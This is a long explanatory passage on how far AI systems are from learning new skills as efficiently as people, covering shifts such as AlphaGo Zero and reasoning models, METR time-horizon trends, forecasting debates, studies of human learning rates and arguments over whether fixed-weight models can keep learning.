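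A tenfold saving is still far short of a millionfold one. Mandal and colleagues trained their system on 100 million tokens, less than half the number of words that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. That is roughly a child's supply of language, and the system went over it hundreds of times. It correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren on which guessing would get about 25 per cent. Nobody has yet published the same experiment at the scale of a leading model, though Kim and colleagues found similar savings from 200 million up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist.

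### Three earlier changes of method

AI researchers have changed methods several times, and some of those changes did away with a kind of human data that had seemed necessary.

The clearest case is Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, first learned to imitate strong players' moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 to 11. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games alone, and it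 predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did but played worse.

A graph of how well programs learned from human games could not have shown how well a program would do without them. Learning through self-play was an old idea, though. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached nearly championship level that way in the early 1990s, and AlphaGo had done part of its learning that way. For both AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, people supplied the rules, the definition of a win, the method of searching ahead and a network suited to a board. AlphaGo Zero also needed far more practice than a person. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games, roughly 2 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's total.

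Until about 2020, the usual approach to language tasks was to collect thousands of labelled examples of each task and train a model on them. OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its context window. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that, with 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. BERT-Large, an older model trained specifically on those tasks, scored 69.0, and the best specially trained system scored 89.0.

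Researchers had already shown that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and GPT-3's loss was about what they would have expected from that trend. But they couldn't tell from the trend which tasks a model with that loss could do. The best hint was GPT-2, which had done some tasks without special training a year earlier, though mostly badly. GPT-3 still learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of mostly human writing. Companies soon went back to collecting demonstrations as well, because the model could attempt almost any task but did few well enough to sell. The new method had removed the need for a separate dataset for every small task, but an industry supplying expert data still grew up.

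The most recent of these changes came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method. One of its models, R1-Zero, was trained on problems with checkable answers, without demonstrations of how to reason. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during this training. The model still needed ordinary pre-training, on data that included worked solutions, and a supply of problems with known answers. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added some demonstrations to make the reasoning readable.

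Patel has used this case to argue that simple ideas take a long time to develop. Training a model on mathematics and code that a computer can check sounds straightforward, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. The blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies that most of that time was spent coming up with the idea and committing to it. It estimates that OpenAI needed only about four months to finish once it knew the idea worked. Both may be right, and together they suggest that outsiders would get little warning of a new method.

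The change sped up a trend that people were already watching. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months, rather than every seven, would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, equivalent to two extra years of progress. The faster pace has lasted, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A forecast made in 2023 by extending the trend would be far too low by now, even though horizons never jumped suddenly.

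Extending the new trend line is risky too. Patel complains that people use the reputation of pre-training, where loss fell predictably over many orders of magnitude of computation, to justify confident forecasts about reinforcement learning, which has no well-fitted public trend. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, pieced together from OpenAI's benchmark charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to give a boost comparable to one new GPT generation. The past year's results suggest that estimate is too pessimistic about overall progress, but companies also improved pre-training and much else during that time, so we can't tell from those results how much reinforcement learning contributed.

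All three changes worked, and the many ideas that failed are much harder to count, so we can't use these examples to estimate the odds that current research will succeed. They do show that methods can stop needing a kind of human data fairly suddenly. But each new method relied on something else that was plentiful: unlimited games, a huge stock of text, or problems with checkable answers. None of them produced a system that could learn from as little experience as a person does.

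### Patel's dilemma

Patel argues that AI companies' own spending counts against AI soon being able to teach itself. In December 2025 they were buying training environments to teach models how to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, these purchases are pointless, and if they won't, general AI isn't near.

But a company can hedge. Suppose a set of accounting tasks costs $10 million and brings in an extra $2 million a month. It pays for itself in five months, so it's worth buying even if the company is certain that a self-teaching model will make it obsolete in a year. Buying it shows only that the company doesn't count on such a model within five months. A company that is unsure has even more reason to buy. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that collecting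 data on white-collar tasks would make commercial sense even if AI progress stalled completely.

Patel accepts that common tools such as browsers are worth teaching once, during training, but says that models have no robust way to learn company-specific skills. He may well be right, but spending on training doesn't show that AI companies expect this problem to last. A company that expected to solve it in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year.

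Others reply that skill-by-skill training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel compares this to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He thinks it very unlikely that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He adds that an automated AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so companies that teach models this skill must think the teaching is necessary. Here too, the simpler explanation is that companies teach it because consultants' slides are worth money.

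The dilemma also leaves out the cases between a model that can't learn on the job and one that learns as well as a person. A model that could master a new program from a hundred corrections would be a big advance, and it would still benefit from having practised similar programs beforehand. Patel himself predicted that companies would release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and that it would improve over years, as in-context learning has since GPT-3.

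### Steady progress or a new route

If new methods usually arrive in weak versions first, people should get some warning of a self-teaching AI, and the first company to build one probably wouldn't get far ahead of its rivals. Patel argues that rivals would learn how the first version worked by using it, then copy and slightly improve it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, described a possible path in his reply to Patel. Companies would first train the model further every week on data that includes its experience at work, then do so every day, and later replace this clumsy arrangement with something better. He expected all this to take far less time than Patel did.

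Ryan Greenblatt thinks models' difficulty learning on the job is a matter of degree. In comments quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, replied that this looked like the kind of limitation that holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick". His example of such a trick was reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, the method behind o1.

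Greenblatt doubts that better training environments will be such a trick. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argues that the existing trend already includes such improvements. Better environments probably drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and without a steady supply of similar advances the trend would have flattened. Even if companies had neglected environments until recently, they would have to move people to this work from other projects that were nearly as valuable. He also doubts that models will suddenly become able to build good environments for themselves, because they would first help engineers build mediocre ones, and the benefit would come gradually.

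He allows for exceptions. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly generative pre-training, starting with GPT-1. That suggests about one a decade, though he would accept one every seven years or every twenty. At one a decade, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 40 per cent.

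His own forecast soon proved too slow for easily checked software tasks. In 2025 he wrote that, on the existing trend, models would in about three years be able to do half of the self-contained tasks of this kind that take a professional a month. By March 2026 he thought they probably already could, at least where a task required few new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that he had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's, but they seemed to be around twenty times longer. When a task is easy to check, a company can train a model on it more easily, and the model can also write its own tests and keep correcting its work indefinitely. A model that reliably notices its mistakes can complete a longer task mainly by spending more time on it.

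This was faster than he expected, but it doesn't show that models are close to learning any field by themselves, because the surprise came where results are easiest to check. Greenblatt found that models still had poor judgement about what to try and which results were good, and that this judgement was improving much more slowly and didn't carry over well from one field to another. He suspects that such judgement comes mainly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the field concerned. That is what we would expect if each field still needs its own material.

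The best-known attack on extrapolation is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which is partly a history of failed forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, calculated that supercomputers would match it by 2010, and predicted human-level AI at about that time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't appear. Yudkowsky says that its arrival date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

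Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system with known methods, then projected when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. She allowed for better methods by assuming that the computation needed for a given task would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that if the projected route was going to take decades, researchers would look for a quicker one instead of just making the same methods more efficient, and would get there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

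He argued that past progress contradicts the assumption that better methods only ever make computation a few times more useful. If the assumption were true, a team with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He thought this plainly wrong, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find out how to train networks with more than a few layers. The fixed-data experiments contain a smaller example. With 200 million tokens and ordinary settings, Kim and colleagues' models eventually got worse as they grew, so no multiple of the computation would have brought them to the loss that strong weight decay made possible.

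So far, though, AI progress has followed the extrapolated trends more closely than Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra was projecting. It counts two bends in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, and concludes that neither was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. The second is debatable. Yudkowsky had warned that someone could always find a trend that had continued in hindsight, and whether reasoning models count as a new method or a bend in the old trend depends partly on which graph one picks.

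Cotra's dates nevertheless now look too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30 per cent more useful each year, based mainly on a study of image recognition, and said that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Later measurements put the improvement at about 200 per cent a year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she had assumed, a difference of about 230-fold over five years. With the measured numbers, an updated version of her model puts human-level AI at around 2030. Yudkowsky was right that growing knowledge would bring the date forward and that nobody knew how to graph it, but most of that knowledge went into making the existing approach faster.

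## What studies of human learners show

People who expect AI to teach itself often have a gifted person in mind, such as Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old or Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who learned much of his subject alone from books. Stories about prodigies usually leave out what the learner already knew, what material they used and how long they took, all of which are needed for a comparison with machines.

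### A boy who learned calculus from 400 problems

In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak describes one pupil, M, who took only the ordinary mathematics classes for his age. For three years, M had also talked about mathematics with Skycak for an hour each weekend, or about 150 hours in total. Skycak taught him algebra mostly by asking questions. He would tell M that 2x + 3 equals 11, without showing him a method, and M would usually work out x himself. Occasionally M needed a hint, such as that x² = 9 has a second solution.

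Halfway through seventh grade, M decided to prepare for Advanced Placement Calculus BC, an American exam that covers roughly a year of university calculus. Over about twelve months, he spent an hour a week with Skycak and did about 400 homework problems and three or four practice exams. He got the top mark, 5 out of 5. Skycak was also teaching calculus to a class of five students who had scored in the top tenth on a placement test. They worked for an hour every school day and answered about 4,000 questions each, ten times as many as M. Two of them got a 5, and the class average was 3.6.

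This is one tutor's account of one exceptional boy, and it is part of an argument that talent matters. Still, it shows how little practice a person may need. M learned from very little material, but he had a lot of expert help. Skycak chose the topics and nearly all of the material, cut the course down to its essentials, set the problems and pointed out what M had missed.

### How much people differ

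Programmes for gifted children have taught larger groups very quickly. The best known is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Orbiter's *Watching the Whiz Kids* traces it to 1968, when Professor Julian Stanley met Joseph Bates, a twelve-year-old who was taking a university computing course and went on to teach programming to graduate students. George (1976) reports in *Accelerating Mathematics Instruction for the Mathematically Talented* that the first two fast-paced classes covered four and a half years of precalculus mathematics in about 120 hours.

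A school that gives 150 hours of mathematics lessons a year would take 675 hours to cover the same material, between five and six times as long. But the pupils also did homework, and the organisers took only volunteers who had done well on difficult tests. Such tests select children who already know a lot as well as those who learn fast, so learning speed can't explain the whole difference. The programme's staff were hardly neutral either, since Stanley, Lupkowski and Assouline (1990), in *Eight considerations for mathematically talented youth*, describe it as a strong advocate of acceleration since its founding in 1971.

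Chess players have numerical ratings, which make it possible to study their learning over longer periods. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had practised in each year of their lives. For 34 players who had become masters, reaching that level took an average of 11,053 hours, but the quickest needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608, nearly eight times as many. Solitary study alone ranged from 728 to 16,120 hours, a factor of 22. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

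Few people can accurately recall their practice hours from decades ago, so faulty memory may exaggerate the extremes. Starting age also matters. About one in four players who took up chess seriously by age 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Magnus Carlsen learned the moves at five or six, hardly played until he was eight, and became a grandmaster at thirteen.

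A much larger study of ordinary students seems to point the other way. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues, in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), analysed 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students gave to online exercises in mathematics, science and languages. For student *i* practising skill *k*, they modelled the probability p of a correct answer as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T,

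where T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and it is 0 when p is 50 per cent. The first bracket is the starting level, an average θ adjusted for the student and the skill. The second is the learning rate, with the same two adjustments.

Students started at very different levels but learned at similar rates. Those in the lower half began at about 55 per cent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 per cent, while each question typically added about 2.5 percentage points. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, express the results as the number of questions a student needs to reach 80 per cent. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 questions, and one at the 75th needed about 4. For learning rate, a student at the 25th percentile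 needed 8 and one at the 75th needed 7.

Others have found the same pattern. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali repeated the analysis on about 820,000 answers from more than 15,000 users of a mathematics tutoring program made by the researchers' own company. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* covers over 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course. The students differed greatly in what they knew at the start, but their mathematical preparation had almost no effect on how fast they improved.

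Skycak objects that students usually get a lecture or some reading before the exercises, and the model counts whatever they learn from it as starting knowledge. Suppose one student understands the explanation at once, starts at 75 per cent and reaches 80 per cent after about 3.5 questions. Her log-odds rise from 1.10 to 1.39, or 0.08 per question. Another only half understands, starts at 55 per cent and needs 13 questions to reach 80. His log-odds rise from 0.20 to 1.39, or 0.09 per question, so by the model's measure he learns slightly faster. This objection is serious for anyone applying the result to AI, because a self-teaching system would have to get much of its knowledge from explanations.

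Lee and colleagues found that uneven amounts of practice can also make students' learning rates look more alike. Some students practised a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times, partly because tutoring programs often move students on once they have mastered a skill. In one dataset, 16 per cent of the practice sequences contained 80 per cent of the answers. Improvement usually slows with practice, so a straight line fitted to a long sequence is flatter than one fitted to its first few attempts. When the researchers used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed.

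Combining their typical values gives a rough estimate of this effect. With all the data, a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate improves about 1.8 times as fast as one who is one standard deviation below it. With only the first ten attempts, the ratio is about 2.5.

That is still well short of the eightfold range in chess, but Koedinger's team measured improvement on one small skill at a time, with feedback after each mistake. Becoming a chess master means combining thousands of small skills over many years, often with nobody to say what went wrong. Small advantages, especially in memory, can add up over that time. Skycak's impression was that M forgot less than 1 per cent of what he had learned each day, while other good students forgot about 10 per cent. Someone who forgets that fast has to keep relearning, which would barely show in ten questions on one skill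 but would greatly slow their progress over several years.

Whichever estimate is right, people differ little in learning efficiency compared with the gap between people and machines, which is a factor of thousands or more. A self-teaching AI would be a huge advance even if it learned only as efficiently as an average trainee, rather than as efficiently as Carlsen or M.

### What people bring to a new task

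One explanation for why ordinary people learn so quickly is that almost nothing is completely new to them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a simple game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids spikes and monsters to fetch a key and open a door. They made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution, and recruited 120 people online to play each one. Each person played only one version, without being told the goal.

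| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like coins and ice cream, and useful objects look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
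| Decoy blocks hide the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues missing, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The twenty-minute figure may understate the difficulty if the people who gave up would have taken longest.

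The most general knowledge helped players most. They lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key or a spike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of how much they helped players, starting with the idea of an object at around two months.

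The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which people finished in about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers changed the pictures to remove their meaning, people needed about 6,500. The program needed about 4 million either way. It slowed markedly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns the same way.

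Prior knowledge therefore explains a lot, but perhaps not everything. At the same rate, people would make roughly 60,000 key presses in twenty minutes, still far below 4 million, and they were playing the harder game. But they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move characters and that games have goals. A game in which this knowledge didn't help either would make the comparison fairer. The researchers built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

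Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Measuring the gap with machines

Comparisons of language learning usually set the 200 million words that a person takes in by adulthood against the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model, which is about 50,000 to a million times as much. But the model learns more than one person's education covers. Gwern doubts that anyone alive could come near even a weak language model on a quiz as broad as the ones researchers give to models, and notes that models often memorise whole pages after training on them once. Some of the extra text goes toward this breadth, so the ratio overstates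 how much a model would need to learn what one person knows, though nobody has worked out by how much.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares a teenager's 20 hours or so of driving practice with the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. Even counting all sixteen years of the teenager's earlier life, he puts the difference at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000. As a rough check, sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system, which at 30 miles an hour is 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times as long, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles.

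Neither figure measures how much driving the systems needed. Companies keep collecting miles because they are running a service, and because a driverless car has to handle rare events more reliably than a new teenage driver does. A car's computer is also small. Tesla's has room for about 32 billion weights, roughly one for every 3,000 synapses in a human brain. A small network generally needs more data than a large one to reach the same level.

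StarCraft II, a strategy video game, gives a cleaner comparison because humans and the AI learn the same game. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league after imitating nearly a million human games and then playing against itself. One sceptic of near-term human-level AI estimated the self-play at 60,000 years. He assumed, very generously, that a professional had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of continuous play. On these numbers, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as the professional.

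Both numbers are doubtful. A later calculation from AlphaStar's published training details gives 13,300 years of self-play, which reduces the ratio to about 570. But no professional has practised for 23 years without a break. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of practice, the ratio is about 12,000 using the lower estimate of self-play and 53,000 using the higher one. The gap is large under any reasonable assumptions, though AlphaStar began without the years of general experience that every human player has.

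### Why people need less data

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like a large trained network. This is a reply to people who say that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, so it's unfair to count only what a person sees in one lifetime. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, they could store 750 megabytes, and only 1 or 2 per cent of them code for proteins. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, or about 13,000 times as much as the whole genome.

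Evolution could still have passed on something smaller and very useful. The assumption that similar things behave alike takes only a few words to state, yet players needed about three more minutes without it. Patel himself thinks evolution probably set the learning process and its goals. Asterisk describes how this works in songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song, so the bird has, in effect, a built-in verifier. No one has found an equally specific mechanism for learning tax law, though curiosity and the wish to impress a teacher might partly serve the same purpose.

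Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why it costs so much to teach models new skills after pre-training. Companies still hire large numbers of specialists to teach a pre-trained model each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This argument is better, but it works less well for things that models can learn from the context window. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the manual once. Models fall furthest behind people on skills that nobody can explain in writing.

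Another objection is that people take in much more than words. By one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes in the first twelve years of life, compared with about 80 terabytes in the largest training text reported by an open model's makers. Gwern answers that most of the visual data is repetition. Someone who looks at a screen all afternoon receives billions of bits but learns little from most of them.

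People who are blind or deaf from birth provide better evidence. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, yet children born blind grow up just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This shows that the amount of sensory data explains very little about intelligence, though not that a mind could manage without any senses, since blind people still hear, touch things and move around. Physical experience hasn't helped machines much so far either. According to Gwern, training on robot data has not improved models at other tasks, while robots have gained a lot from models trained on text.

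The remaining explanation is that people have a more useful kind of experience, which is the main explanation in the 2026 essay on "dissolving" the gap. The essay cites the video-game experiment in support. Results from Atari games also fit this explanation. After two hours of play on each of 26 games, an improved version of EfficientZero beat the human score on 15 of them, mostly fast games with frequent rewards. It did very badly on games that require long exploration before scoring. In the detective game Private Eye, people, who already know what a detective is supposed to do, scored about 70,000 points, while the system scored 100.

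In another experiment, researchers wrote basic ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. The program didn't use deep learning, so it isn't evidence about how efficiently deep learning can work. But together with the results from the slower human players, it is good evidence that these ideas save a lot of practice.

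Byrnes replied, using his example of the learner driver, that no known algorithm could use general experience as well as a person does. If he is right, experience explains why people learn quickly, but giving a machine the same experience wouldn't be enough for it to learn as quickly. The essay's author partly agreed. He thought a few algorithmic ideas were still missing, especially for building a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but he expected them to resemble existing methods.

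The essay also suggests that brains, like EfficientZero, get more from each real experience by simulating others. Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison any closer. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number would still matter even if all but 100 of them had happened "in its head". People don't have time to imagine that many games, because playing chess in their head takes up most of their attention. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run much faster simulations unconsciously. Byrnes found this implausible, and nobody in the discussion had direct evidence either way.

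Gwern thinks the answer may lie in the brain's size and how it trains. The scaling-law calculation implies that extra parameters alone would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten, but that applies to ordinary training. Gwern proposes training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, changing the weights by very large amounts at each step. Such a network would remember few details and perform badly for most of its training, then settle on general rules near the end. This might explain why people forget whole pages but rarely make the bizarre mistakes that models do. The proposal is speculative, but researchers could test it by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

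Gwern is skeptical that choosing what to study explains why children learn efficiently, because they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. A carefully ordered curriculum doesn't seem to explain it either. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, entries that ordered the material to make learning easier gained little from it.

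People can learn a new field quickly when they start with enough knowledge and use it well, and M's 400 problems are a fair example. A machine with equally rich knowledge and an equally good way of using it could presumably do the same. The dispute is over which of these today's models lack. If they mainly lack the knowledge, broader training should steadily reduce the amount of new material that each field requires. If they lack a good way of using it, companies could keep adding fields for years and still have to teach the next one almost from the beginning.

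## Whether lasting learning requires changing a model's weights

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything it learns in use has to fit in its context window or in notes it can reread later. If that is enough, today's models could teach themselves new fields with longer context windows and better note-keeping. If it isn't, companies will have to keep training models after release, and the known ways of doing this tend to damage what a model already knows.

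### Byrnes's case against fixed weights

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning broadly, as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. An assistant that saves each customer's preferences in a file might qualify. Byrnes wants a stricter definition, in which "real" continual learning needs a procedure for choosing actions and a rule that permanently changes the weights so that later choices are better. In his view, AlphaZero and the human brain both work this way. Such a learner can start from almost nothing and become an expert, because each thing it learns helps it learn the next, and it can discover things that nobody around it knows.

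He complains that people in AI often treat the problem as one of losing track of information. A good set of notes couldn't give a 15-year-old the equivalent of twenty years in a profession, and no context window, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing real geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. They would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. Over a single minute, the models might keep up with the geniuses, since people can't learn much in a minute either. One commenter objected that the geniuses would soon run out of data. A lack of data would limit progress in medicine more than in mathematics, so mathematics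 is the fairer test.

Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, so perhaps they could pick up human learning by imitation too. Byrnes argues that they can't, using a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. Suppose engineers record one as it improves from random play over a million steps. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict its next move, and then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes's reasoning goes like this:

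1. The Q-network improves because it keeps changing its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. To continue from where the recording stops, the frozen transformer would have to work out how the Q-network's weights would have changed by then.
3. It would therefore have to simulate a different learning algorithm through millions of updates, using only its own temporary activity.
4. Training finds the transformer that best matches the recording, but no transformer of practical size can do all that.
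5. So the transformer may copy the play it saw, but it won't go on to discover much better play.

Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner with infinite computation, could imitate the Q-network as it learns, because the network's learning algorithm is one of the programs it considers. In practice, Byrnes says, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other.

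Some kinds of learning don't require changing a model's weights. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but with its weights frozen, the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. However, that strategy only needs a running tally for each machine, which is far easier to simulate than millions of changes to a large network.

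Other researchers have trained networks on the learning histories of game-playing programs and reported that the networks could then learn by themselves with their weights frozen. Byrnes suspects that the networks had mostly copied good strategies. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss, then does it in two, has learned how to beat that boss but not how to learn. To test for this, he suggests ending the recorded history well before the game-playing program has finished improving, then checking whether the network outperforms the best play it saw. A commenter thought a published graph already showed a network doing so, but withdrew the claim after looking again.

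Companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, so the argument about imitation doesn't directly cover the models people use. Byrnes admitted he had been a bit loose about this. Another commenter pointed out that his more general claim is about transformers with fixed weights, however they were trained.

### What written notes can carry

Byrnes imagines a language model whose training text contains no trace of linear algebra or of anything that depends on it. He strongly predicts that if someone put linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. He predicts the same even if the model also had the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject. Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, offer a partial test of this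 prediction.

His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. A student who finds a sentence about row operations meaningless comes back to it a few weeks later, when her brain has changed enough to make sense of it, whereas a model with fixed weights is in the same state at every reading.

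The technical part of the argument is about serial depth, meaning the longest chain of steps in which each one needs the result of the one before. A transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. Write h(t, l) for what the network has worked out at position t in the text after layer l. Then

h(t, l) = F_l( h(1, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1) ).

Each layer can use the output of the layer below it at the current position or any earlier one. Layer 30 can therefore use layer 29's output from page one, but layer 4 can't. A model with L layers can perform at most L steps in sequence, whether it has read one page or a thousand, so a longer textbook only increases how much it can compute in parallel.

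The model can get around this limit by writing. The top layer's result determines the next token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack, so after T written tokens the chain can be roughly L × T steps long. With the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B and 10,000 tokens of notes, that is 800,000 steps. However, each token carries at most 17 bits from one pass to the next, because the model chooses it from about 128,000 possibilities. The top layer's result contains about 131,000 bits (8,192 numbers at 16 bits each).

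A commenter who disagreed with Byrnes thought this might be enough. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write itself a good explanation. It also caches activations, the intermediate results for each token, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The activations cached at the explanation's final full stop might sum up the whole idea, even in the early layers. The model could then use them when processing later tokens, much as it uses its weights. The commenter thought current models were bad at this, but that reinforcement learning on longer tasks could make them better.

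Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Adding notes only makes a longer textbook, he argued, and the model still has to read it "with fresh eyes" for every new token. If no textbook could get a newcomer from matrices to eigenvectors in one pass through the layers, the model couldn't write one that did. He added that even if the student could send her notes back in time to herself, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

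The commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when one wasn't working, and try another. This would be slow and messy, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require such in-depth learning, since models already know the statistics and computer science that research draws on.

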